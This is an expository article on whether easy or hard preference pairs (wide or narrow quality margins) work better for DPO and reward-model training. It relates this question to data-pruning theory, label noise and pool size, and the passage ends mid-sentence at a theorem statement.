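# Easy or Hard Preference Pairs: How the Best Choice Depends on the Amount of Data

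## Preference pairs, margins and data budgets

Preference optimization trains language models on comparisons. Each prompt in the training data has two responses, one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable. Developers use the method after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and then to imitate good examples of the task (supervised fine-tuning). One reason they use it is that people usually find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one.

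A preference pair is easy when the gap in quality between its two answers is wide, and hard when the gap is narrow. A correct proof and a page of gibberish make an easy pair, while two competent proofs that differ only in polish make a hard one. Difficulty here describes the pair, not the prompt, so even a very difficult question yields an easy pair if one of the two answers fails completely.

Training on a well-chosen part of the available preference pairs can work better than training on a larger dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) selected about 190,000 pairs from five public datasets. All eight models they trained had a higher average score with this mixture than with the largest of the five datasets, which has 272,898 pairs. They selected on several signals at once, including prompt quality and task type, so their result does not show whether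 easy or hard pairs are more worth keeping. A theory of data pruning from supervised learning predicts that easy examples are best when data are scarce and hard ones are best when data are plentiful. Testing this on preference pairs requires exact definitions of difficulty and quantity, but the literature defines both loosely.

### How a pair gets its label

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard recipe. A fine-tuned model writes two responses to a prompt $x$, and a human labeller picks one. The pick is the chosen response $y_w$ (w for winning), and the other is the rejected response $y_l$ (l for losing). The responses can also come from different sources. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used several versions of their own model and human-written summaries.

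The labeller need not be a person either. It can be a large general-purpose model that grades responses according to written instructions, or a reward model, which is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. People waver over close calls, but a reward model gives the same two responses the same scores every time, and the higher-scoring one is always preferred. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, point out that such labels are deterministic, whereas the usual theory treats a label as the outcome of a weighted coin toss.

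### The Bradley-Terry model

That theory is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward, which nobody observes. If two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt have true rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the probability of preferring the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2),$$

where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two rewards matters. Call the better response's true reward minus the worse one's the true margin.

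If three pairs have true margins of 0.2, 1 and 3, the labeller picks the better response with probability $\sigma(0.2) = 0.55$, $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ and $\sigma(3) = 0.95$. The label is therefore wrong with probability 0.45, 0.27 and 0.05. Under this model, label noise is concentrated in the hard pairs, which have small margins, so keeping only those pairs also keeps most of the wrong labels.

Real labellers behave roughly like this. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models on human choices and checked how often the higher-scored response was the one people had picked. For models trained on helpfulness data alone, the accuracy closely followed $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in score. Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement between labellers and researchers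 ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers comparing two samples from a single model, to about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest comparisons. Errors are not rare overall. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If two labellers judge independently and follow the same Bradley-Terry probabilities, this means each picks the worse response in at least 16% of cases.

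### From labels to losses

A reward model learns from the labels by making them probable. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model with adjustable parameters $\phi$, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over that set. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the model scores both responses equally, 0.05 when the chosen response is ahead by 3, and 3.05 when it is behind by 3.

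The explicit margin is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. By this measure, a pair is easy when the margin is large and positive, hard when it is near zero, and reversed when it is clearly negative, meaning that the scores contradict the label. When Djuhera and colleagues scored five public datasets with a separate reward model, its scores agreed with the labels on only 70 to 80% of pairs in four of them. Reversed pairs can appear only when the scorer and the labeller differ, because a reward model's scores always agree with labels it assigned itself. Some papers, including that of Huang and colleagues, take the absolute value of the margin, so a badly reversed pair counts as easy. The error rates above apply only to margins on the Bradley-Terry scale, where a gap of 1 is not equivalent to a gap of 1 on a grader's five-point scale.

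In the older two-stage method, reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The language model, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this training. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the language model differs from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

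Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: for any reward $r$, the best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi_r(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

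$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response and far too expensive to compute. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, and the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference. What survives, with its terms regrouped, is the implicit margin,

$$m_\theta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right],$$

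and the DPO loss is the reward-model loss with this margin in place of the difference in scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big].$$

The implicit margin measures how much more the training has raised the chosen response's probability than the rejected one's. It comes from the model being trained, while the explicit margin comes from an outside scorer. The same pair can be high on one margin and low on the other.

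### What a well-learned pair still contributes

Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for DPO is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The inner bracket is the direction that raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ weights it. The weight is 0.05 when the model already ranks the pair correctly with an implicit margin of 3, 0.5 at a margin of zero, and 0.95 at a margin of −3, where the model ranks the pair incorrectly. The bracket varies in size from pair to pair, but a weight of 0.05 shrinks it greatly, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost no effect on training.

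This is not an argument against easy pairs in general, though it is sometimes taken as one. At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so every implicit margin is zero and every pair has the same weight of 0.5, however easy an outside scorer rates it. The weight falls only as the model learns the pair. Ranking pairs by implicit margin therefore requires either some training first or margins from another model.

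The weight also determines where learning should stop. If the earlier pair with a true margin of 1 were labeled many times, each label would be correct with probability 0.73 and wrong with probability 0.27. Once the implicit margin reaches 1, a correct label widens it with weight 0.27 and a wrong label narrows it with weight 0.73. These updates cancel on average, so the model settles at the true margin. Deterministic labels from a reward model always favor the same response, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens, without limit. Human datasets mostly have a single label per pair, so any cancelling has to happen across similar pairs.

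### Three budgets under one name

In papers on data selection, "data budget" can mean the size of the pool (all the pairs available before selection), the number of pairs kept for training, or the number of labels bought. To answer the pruning question, a study must report both the pool size and the number of pairs kept.

Suppose one developer has a pool of 60,000 pairs, another has 12,000, and each trains on 6,000, so their keep fractions are 10% and 50%. Assume that the true margins in both pools are spread evenly between 0 and 3 and that both developers rank the pairs perfectly. Under Bradley-Terry, their training sets are as follows.

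| Pool | Pairs kept | Hardest pairs: margins | Wrong labels | Easiest pairs: margins | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 6,000 | 0 to 1.5 | 33% | 1.5 to 3 | 10% |
| 60,000 | 6,000 | 0 to 0.3 | 46% | 2.7 to 3 | 5% |

Both developers would report training on "the 6,000 hardest pairs", but the first one's labels are close to coin tosses, while the second one's set contains plenty of moderately clear comparisons. If hard pairs did well in one study and badly in the other, the number of training pairs could not explain the difference, because both used 6,000. Cutting a pool of 6,000 down to 600 again gives a keep fraction of 10%, with margins covering the same ranges as in the table's last row, but leaves a tenth as many pairs for training. A fair test has to vary the pool size and report the keep fraction each time.

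Training on fewer pairs doesn't always mean buying fewer labels. If all 60,000 pairs already have labels, discarding 54,000 of them saves computing time but does not reduce labelling costs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, study the opposite case, in which responses are cheap and human judgements are expensive. They generate many responses per prompt and then decide which comparisons to send to labellers. Four responses make six possible pairs, and sixteen make 120. Until someone labels a pair, neither response is marked as chosen, so a scorer can estimate how wide the gap is, but nobody can tell whether the score will contradict the label. A pair can also have more than one label. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually bought one label per comparison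 so that they could cover more comparisons.

### The datasets and the yardsticks

Much of the evidence on easy and hard pairs comes from a few public datasets. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains 63,967 prompts with four responses each, drawn from 17 models. It has no human labels. Instead, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Cui and colleagues count 340,025 pairs in the dataset, but many users train on one pair per prompt, which is why pools of about 60,000 pairs appear. Because the dataset includes the scores, users can compute an explicit margin without further labeling. The scores are coarse, however, and Djuhera and colleagues note pairs in which both responses have the same score and the choice between them is arbitrary.

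Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset comes from crowdworkers who chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. Bai and colleagues report about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. The dataset also leaves out every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference, so some of the hardest pairs were already missing before any pruning.

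TL;DR, the summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues, has 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. When they dropped the labels that labellers had little confidence in, their reward model became less accurate. This is mild evidence in favour of hard pairs, but the filtered dataset was also smaller, so we can infer little from it about how hard pairs compare with an equal number of easy ones.

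Most studies evaluate their finished models on one or both of two automatic benchmarks. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both respond to each instruction, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's response is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. Such judges tend to favor long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the baseline model's win rate was 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked to be detailed. The paper corrects for this by fitting a regression that separates the effect of length from the effects of the model and the instruction, then setting the length difference to zero. In the same test, the resulting length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Its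 rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, was 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the uncorrected win rate.

Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts for qualities such as specificity and domain knowledge and kept 500, mostly technical problems. A judge model compares each response with one from an older GPT-4, in both orders, to cancel any bias toward the response shown first. Version 2.0, which *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) uses, contains 500 difficult queries and 250 creative-writing ones.

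Both benchmarks measure how a language model rates chat responses. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a raw win rate can reach about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one selection rule is better than another. GPT-4 also supplied the labels in UltraFeedback, and a closely related model judges AlpacaEval 2, so training on the first and testing on the second applies much the same preferences twice. Within those limits, experiments can test whether the best margin to keep changes as the pool grows.

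## The pruning theory: easy examples for small datasets, hard ones for large

The pruning theory starts from a pattern in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce given labels. Test error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, but the power is small, so going from 3% error to 2% can take ten times as much data. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) took this as a sign that most new examples repeat what the model has already learned, and that a developer could discard many of them with little loss of accuracy. Earlier pruning methods discarded the easy examples. Sorscher and colleagues solved a simple mathematical model of pruning and found that, for small datasets, it is better to discard the hard ones.

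### A teacher, a probe and a student

Their model uses perceptrons, which are among the simplest classifiers. A perceptron multiplies each of the $N$ numbers in an input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The procedure has four steps.

1. A teacher perceptron with weights $\mathbf{T}$ labels a pool of $P$ inputs. Each input $\mathbf{x}$ consists of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and its label is $y = \text{sign}(\mathbf{T}\cdot\mathbf{x})$.
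2. A second perceptron, the probe, scores every example by its margin, $m = \mathbf{J}_{\text{probe}}\cdot(y\,\mathbf{x})$. Large margins mark easy examples and small ones mark hard examples.
3. Pruning keeps a fraction $f$ of the pool, either the examples with the smallest margins or those with the largest.
4. A new perceptron, the student, trains from scratch on what is left until it separates the two classes by the widest possible gap.

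The student's test error is the share of fresh inputs, drawn from the original distribution, on which it disagrees with the teacher.

The teacher's weights define a boundary that divides the input space in two. If the weight vectors have length one, an example's margin with respect to the teacher is its distance from that boundary.

Three quantities determine the outcome. The first is the number of examples per parameter in the pool, $\alpha_{\text{tot}} = P/N$. The second is the number of kept examples per parameter, $\alpha_{\text{prune}} = f\alpha_{\text{tot}}$, where $f$ is the fraction of the pool that is kept. The third is the angle $\theta$ between the probe's weights and the teacher's, which measures how good the score is. At $\theta = 0$ the probe ranks every example correctly. A perceptron at angle $\theta$ from the teacher mislabels a fraction $\theta/\pi$ of inputs, so a probe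 10 degrees off mislabels 5.6% of them.

### Why the best choice switches

Suppose that the score is perfect. Each input has one component along the teacher's direction, which determines the label, and $N-1$ irrelevant ones. The component along the teacher's direction averages 1.27 in size in the easiest half of the pool and 0.32 in the hardest half. A student with little data cannot do much better than average its examples, each multiplied by its label, relying on the irrelevant components to cancel. Easy examples push that average towards the teacher about four times as strongly as hard ones.

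With plenty of data, the student has already learned roughly the right direction. It classifies the easy examples correctly whether or not it trains on them, so only examples near the boundary can reveal the small error that remains. Sorscher and colleagues describe this as the difference between coarse and fine information about the target.

To get exact errors they use the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random datasets, which is accurate when $N$ and $P$ are both large. Let $R$ be the cosine of the angle between student and teacher, so that the test error is $\arccos(R)/\pi$, and let $\kappa$ be the student's smallest margin on its own training examples. For a perfect score, their equations amount to

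$$1-R^2=\alpha_{\text{prune}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\kappa-t)_+^2\big],\qquad R=\alpha_{\text{prune}}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{z-Rt}{1-R^2}\,(\kappa-t)_+\Big].$$

Here $z$ is the teacher margin of a kept example, and $t$ is the margin the student would give to a new example with the same teacher margin. $t$ is normally distributed with mean $Rz$ and variance $1-R^2$. The term $(\kappa-t)_+$ is the amount by which training must raise the student's margin to reach $\kappa$, or zero if it is already that large. The pruning rule enters the formula only through the distribution of $z$.

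Sorscher and colleagues plot the crossover but do not give values for it. The table lists approximate values, found by solving the two equations numerically, for how many kept examples per parameter the student needs to reach a given test error.

| Test error | Easiest fifth | Easiest half | Random | Hardest half | Hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
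| 10% | 1.6 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |

Hard examples do worse than random ones in the top row but best of all in the bottom row. When pruning keeps half the pool, hard examples overtake random ones at a pool of about 3 examples per parameter and easy ones at about 5. When it keeps a fifth, they do so at about 9 and 11. At 5% error, the difference between easy and hard examples is also larger when pruning keeps a fifth. The easiest fifth needs over 60% more examples than the hardest fifth, while the easiest and hardest halves differ by less than 20%.

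A limiting case explains the switch. If $f$ is tiny, the hardest examples lie almost exactly on the teacher's boundary, so their labels are effectively random for any student that does not already share the teacher's direction. A classical result is that a perceptron with $N$ weights can fit up to about $2N$ random labels. With fewer than $2N$ hard examples, the student therefore fits them all and learns nothing. Above $2N$, only the teacher's direction fits, so keeping hard examples goes from useless to nearly perfect at two kept examples per parameter.

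As the keep fraction falls from a half toward zero, the crossover moves only from 2.5 to 2 *kept* examples per parameter, while the corresponding pool grows without limit. The theory's advice to keep hard examples when the pool is large therefore assumes that the kept set grows with the pool. A developer who always trains on one example per parameter should keep the easy ones, however large the pool is. The two developers described earlier, who keep 6,000 pairs from pools of 12,000 and 60,000, would get nearly the same advice if they trained the same model.

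When Sorscher and colleagues allowed any band of margins in their model, the best band shifted from the easiest examples through intermediate ones to the hardest as the kept set grew. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) gives exact formulas for keep-hard and keep-easy rules in a similar high-dimensional model, along with a family of softer rules in between. It applies them to choosing synthetic training data.

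### Beating the power law

For random data, the student's error falls as $1/\alpha$ once data are plentiful, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. If the student trains on only a fixed fraction of the hardest examples, its error first drops exponentially with the number kept, then follows the same law with a smaller constant. In the table, a student trained on the hardest half reaches 5% error with 4.9 kept examples per parameter, from a pool of 9.8. A student trained on the whole pool needs 9.9. The easy half contributes almost nothing at that size, so discarding it halves the training set, but halving the error again still takes twice as much data.

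A developer can do better by pruning harder as the pool grows. If the developer uses the best combination of pool size and keep fraction for each number of kept examples, the error falls at least exponentially as that number grows. Sorscher and colleagues explain the gain by how much information each example adds. Each additional random example rules out a smaller share of the remaining candidate students, because most random examples land far from the boundary, where all the candidates agree. Under the best pruning schedule, the information per example approaches a constant instead of shrinking towards zero.

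Pruning reduces the number of examples the model trains on, but not the number that must be collected. Training on the hardest fifth reaches 5% error with about a quarter as many examples as random selection needs, but that fifth comes from a pool of 12 examples per parameter, and 9.9 would have been enough without pruning. For error to fall exponentially with the number of kept examples, the pool must also grow roughly exponentially.

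*A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) proposes an alternative to pruning for beating power-law scaling, which is to replace a dataset with a much smaller set of weighted examples. In its simulations, compressing $d$ objects to about $16\sqrt{d}$ doubled the scaling exponent. *Effective Frontiers* (2026), a general theory of scaling laws, mentions pruning as a way to improve scaling rates but leaves the analysis to future work.

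### What an imperfect score costs

This all assumes that the probe points in exactly the same direction as the teacher. If it doesn't, the examples nearest the probe's boundary may be far from the teacher's boundary.

If the probe lies along the first axis and the teacher lies in the plane of the first two, an example's signed distance from the teacher's boundary is $x_1\cos\theta + x_2\sin\theta$. Keeping only the hardest examples by the probe's score pushes $x_1$ towards zero but does not affect $x_2$. The mean squared distance from the teacher's boundary therefore approaches $\sin^2\theta$ as pruning becomes more severe, but never falls below it.

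Below a certain keep fraction, stricter pruning of a large pool gains nothing, and the exponential improvement turns back into a power law. Sorscher and colleagues put this limit at 24% of the pool for a probe 10 degrees off and 46% for one 20 degrees off. For small angles, the limit is proportional to the angle. The probe must be very accurate to benefit from stricter pruning, since even the 10-degree probe labels more than 94% of inputs correctly. They found the same pattern in an experiment on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. With scores from a probe trained for 4 passes through the data, the error stayed above a power-law floor, but with scores from a probe trained for 40 passes, it fell below that floor.

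However, more training does not always give a better score. *UNSEEN* (2025) found that scoring models of moderate ability pruned image datasets best. Very strong models fitted the examples so closely that their scores no longer separated easy examples from hard ones, and weak models had not learned the basic features of each class.

A bad score is a more serious problem for the other half of the theory, the advice to keep easy examples when data are scarce. Sorscher and colleagues choose the angle between probe and teacher freely, so their student can have a tiny dataset and an excellent probe. Cui and Lu (2026) do not allow this in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning*. In their analysis, a developer has a pool of unlabelled examples and can label only some of them. Some of the labels go to randomly chosen examples that train the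 probe, the rest go to examples that the probe selects, and the final classifier trains on both.

With a pool of one example per parameter, keeping easy examples beat keeping hard ones only when the developer could use the teacher's true margins. When the probe had to learn from the same small budget, keeping easy examples was consistently worse, because examples far from a bad probe's boundary align with its mistaken direction and training on them reinforces the mistake. With a pool of eight examples per parameter, selecting hard examples beat random selection in most of Cui and Lu's settings. The two pool sizes fall on either side of the crossovers calculated above for moderate pruning, but the comparison is loose because Cui and Lu fit their classifiers by regularized least squares instead of maximizing the gap between the classes. They also found settings in which a mixture of very easy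 and very hard examples beat either kind alone.

### Tests on real images

The most direct test of the crossover uses CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Sorscher and colleagues scored each image by EL2N, the distance between a briefly trained network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer, averaged over ten such networks. They then trained new ResNet18 networks, a common kind of image classifier, on pruned subsets. As in the perceptron, it was better to keep easy images when the initial set was small and hard ones when it was large. They suggest that earlier researchers missed this switch because those researchers always started from large datasets.

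This is strong evidence that the effect is not limited to perceptrons, since a deep network trained on photographs satisfies almost none of the model's assumptions. But it is only one comparison of easy and hard images, on one dataset with one score. The experiments on SVHN and on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, mainly compare hard images with random ones. In those experiments too, keeping hard images hurt when the initial set was small and helped when it was large, and the error fell faster than the power law for random data.

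On ImageNet the gains from pruning were modest. A network trained on all the images put the right class among its top five guesses 90.8% of the time. The best-known pruning score, memorization, measures how much including an image in the training set raises the chance that a network labels it correctly. With 80% of the images, selecting by memorization gave 90.7% and selecting at random gave 89.9%. With 60%, the figures were 89.0% and 88.2%, and two of the ten scores tested did slightly worse than random selection. Identical training runs differ by about half a percentage point in either direction, so several of the leads over random selection are close to the noise.

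The ImageNet results also depended on a correction for class imbalance. Some classes consist almost entirely of low-scoring images and others of high-scoring ones, so pruning by score removes far more of some classes than others. Sorscher and colleagues guaranteed every class at least half the images it would have had under equal pruning, and the results were worse without this. Preference datasets have no such classes, but they mix coding questions, creative writing and safety refusals, whose typical margins may well differ. Pruning by margin could therefore change the mixture of tasks as well as the difficulty, and a comparison that does not control for the mixture could not separate the two effects.

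The experiment closest to preference optimization is one that used a pretrained model. Sorscher and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned it on subsets of CIFAR-10. Training on only the hardest 10% of the images matched or exceeded the accuracy of training on all of them. A network that starts from random weights can't lose nearly as much data without losing accuracy, as the next experiment shows. Pretraining seems to supply the coarse information that the perceptron gets from easy examples, so the model needs only the fine information. If so, the crossover from easy to hard examples should come at a much smaller pool for a pretrained model.

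### Coverage, random labels and repetition

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, trained networks from scratch on the 10% of CIFAR-10 that a standard difficulty score ranked hardest. The score counts how often a network gets an image right during training and then wrong again. Accuracy was 34.0%, compared with 79.0% for a random 10%. Using the same score to keep 70% of the images gave 95.4%.

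The perceptron theory predicts part of this collapse. Keeping a smaller fraction of the same pool leaves a smaller training set, and a small set of hard examples is worse than a random one. Zheng and colleagues instead argue that hard examples leave much of the data uncovered, since easy images tend to sit in the crowded regions where most test images also fall. Using a trained network's internal features, they measured the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image. It was 0.631 when they kept the hardest 10% and 0.589 when they kept a random 10%. With 70% kept, the two distances were almost equal.

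The two explanations lead to different remedies. The perceptron theory implies that a developer with a small kept set should switch to the easiest examples. Zheng and colleagues instead discard the very hardest images, divide the rest into bands by difficulty, and sample from every band, which raised accuracy to 85.7%. The perceptron model cannot represent the main advantage of this method because its inputs form a single featureless cloud with one straight boundary, so a student that gets the direction right in one region gets it right everywhere. In a task with many separate parts, keeping only the easiest or only the hardest examples can miss some parts entirely. Later methods build on this point. *SubZeroCore* (2025), for example, selects images by both coverage and density, without training a scoring network.

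Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, prove a more general limit on methods that rank examples by a score and keep one end of the ranking. As the pool grows at a fixed keep fraction, the kept examples come to represent only one region of the data, and a model trained on them converges to the best model for that region. If the best model for all the data is different, adding data never closes the gap between the two, whereas random pruning leaves no such gap. Their strongest theorem applies when the model is flexible, labels are partly random given the input, and scores depend on the label. Under those conditions, there is always a keep fraction below which pruning by score does worse than random pruning once data are abundant.

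This does not refute Sorscher and colleagues, because the assumptions differ. The teacher perceptron's labels contain no randomness, and its number of parameters grows with the dataset, a case that Ayed and Hayou say their proofs do not cover. Their experiments agree with both theories. Keeping the hardest examples beat the power law on a synthetic dataset with a straight boundary and no noise, but did badly on curved and noisy datasets when they kept 20% or less of the examples.

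They also propose repairing the method by filling part of the kept set with random examples and giving those examples extra weight in the loss. In a noisy test problem with 10% of the kept set chosen at random, the repaired method typically needed a third to a half as much data as random pruning at moderate keep fractions. At a keep fraction of 10%, random pruning still performed better.

A third objection is that the best choice also depends on computing time. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained models to match images with captions, using either a full pool of 128 million examples or only the 10% whose captions fitted their images best. When training processed 128 million examples in total, the filtered set gave scores 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million, it gave lower scores than the full pool, because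 each filtered example had been used more than 30 times and examples lose value with repetition.

This result doesn't bear directly on the crossover, because the examples were ranked by quality rather than difficulty and the pool stayed fixed. It does point to the number of training passes as a variable that the perceptron theory leaves out, since the student in that theory always trains to completion. Two studies that keep the same pairs may disagree about how much to keep if one makes a single pass over them and the other makes ten. Sorscher and colleagues mostly held the number of passes constant, so their smaller sets also received less training. Training longer on a pruned ImageNet raised accuracy from 90.2% to at most 90.6%.

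### Which assumptions hold for preference pairs

The perceptron looks remote from a language model, but its central structure carries over well. Suppose that a reward model computes its score as a weighted sum of features of the response, $r(x,y) = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}(x,y)$. Whether it prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ then depends only on the sign of

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\big[\mathbf{h}(x,y_1)-\mathbf{h}(x,y_2)\big].$$

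This is a perceptron whose input is the difference between the two responses' features. The labeller's weights correspond to the teacher, a separate scorer's weights to the probe, and the probe's margin to the explicit margin. Easy and hard mean the same thing in both settings. The features will not be normally distributed, but the theory's success on photographs suggests that this matters little for the direction of the effect.

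The theory's assumption of noiseless labels is reasonable for only some preference datasets. A reward model that labels pairs by its own scores is a noiseless teacher, and pruning by the same scores makes the angle between probe and teacher zero. Human labels are noisy, especially for hard pairs. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) extends the theory to imperfect labels.

The theorem of Ayed and Hayou also becomes relevant when labels are noisy, and for preference pairs it matters mainly for the keep-easy rule. Swapping a pair's label only changes the sign of its explicit margin. A pair with a margin near zero stays hard after the swap, so keeping hard pairs does not depend on the label. A pair with a large positive margin becomes a reversed pair, which a keep-easy rule discards. Keeping easy pairs therefore removes many of the labels that disagree with the scorer and makes the remaining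 data look more unanimous than the labellers were.

Preference optimization starts from a model that already writes fluent responses, so it is closer to the fine-tuned vision transformer than to the perceptron student, which was trained from scratch. Hard pairs should therefore become the better choice at smaller pool sizes than in training from scratch, but the theory gives no estimate of how small, because the number of examples per parameter has no clear equivalent in preference optimization. Taken literally, 60,000 pairs and a model with billions of parameters give a ratio near zero, and the advice would always be to keep easy pairs. The same literal reading fails for ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters and still did better with hard images when it had most of CIFAR-10 to choose from.

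The test distribution also changes. The perceptron student is tested on new inputs from the same source as the original pool, and so is a reward model that ranks held-out pairs. A language model on AlpacaEval 2 is judged on responses it writes itself, and training changes those responses. A rule that selects the best pairs for training a model to rank existing answers may therefore not select the best pairs for training one to write new answers.

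Whether keeping easy examples can work for a small pool depends on the kind of margin. A reward model trained on other data can provide accurate explicit margins even for a few hundred new pairs, which is the situation Sorscher and colleagues assume. Implicit margins from a model briefly trained on those same few hundred pairs resemble the low-compute probe of Cui and Lu, and keeping the easy examples was the worse choice with that probe.

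## How wrong labels change the prediction

The noiseless theory assumes that every label in the pool is correct. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, by Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), drops this assumption. In their version, a bad labeller can make easy examples the better choice no matter how large the pool grows, so the crossover to hard examples may never happen.

### A labeller, a pruner and the truth

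The inputs are again normally distributed and the boundary between the two classes is again straight, but there are now three weight vectors, each of length one. The truth $\mathbf{w}_*$ labels the test inputs. The labeller $\mathbf{w}_g$ labels the training pool. The pruner $\mathbf{w}_o$ scores difficulty, as the probe did before. Three cosines describe how well they agree:

$$\rho=\mathbf{w}_g\cdot\mathbf{w}_*,\qquad \rho_*=\mathbf{w}_o\cdot\mathbf{w}_*,\qquad \rho_g=\mathbf{w}_o\cdot\mathbf{w}_g.$$

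As before, a labeller's angle from the truth determines its error rate, so a labeller 36 degrees off mislabels 20% of inputs. Sorscher and colleagues studied the case $\rho=1$.

An input's difficulty depends on its distance $|\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{w}_o|$ from the pruner's boundary. The keep-easy rule selects inputs at a distance of at least $c$, the keep-hard rule selects those at a distance of at most $c$, and $c$ sets the keep fraction. Neither rule uses the label. The student fits the selected examples by regularized least squares. Dohmatob and colleagues derive the student's exact test error when the numbers of examples and input dimensions are both large. In 15 simulated settings with 200 dimensions, their formulas were off by 1.8% on average.

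Their Theorem 2 concerns the data-rich limit, in which the pool holds unlimited examples per dimension and the regularization goes to zero. Let $F(q)$ be the student's test error in that limit under a pruning rule $q$. Fix the keep fraction and suppose that $\rho_g>0$, so that pruner and labeller agree more often than not. Then the rule that minimizes $F$ is

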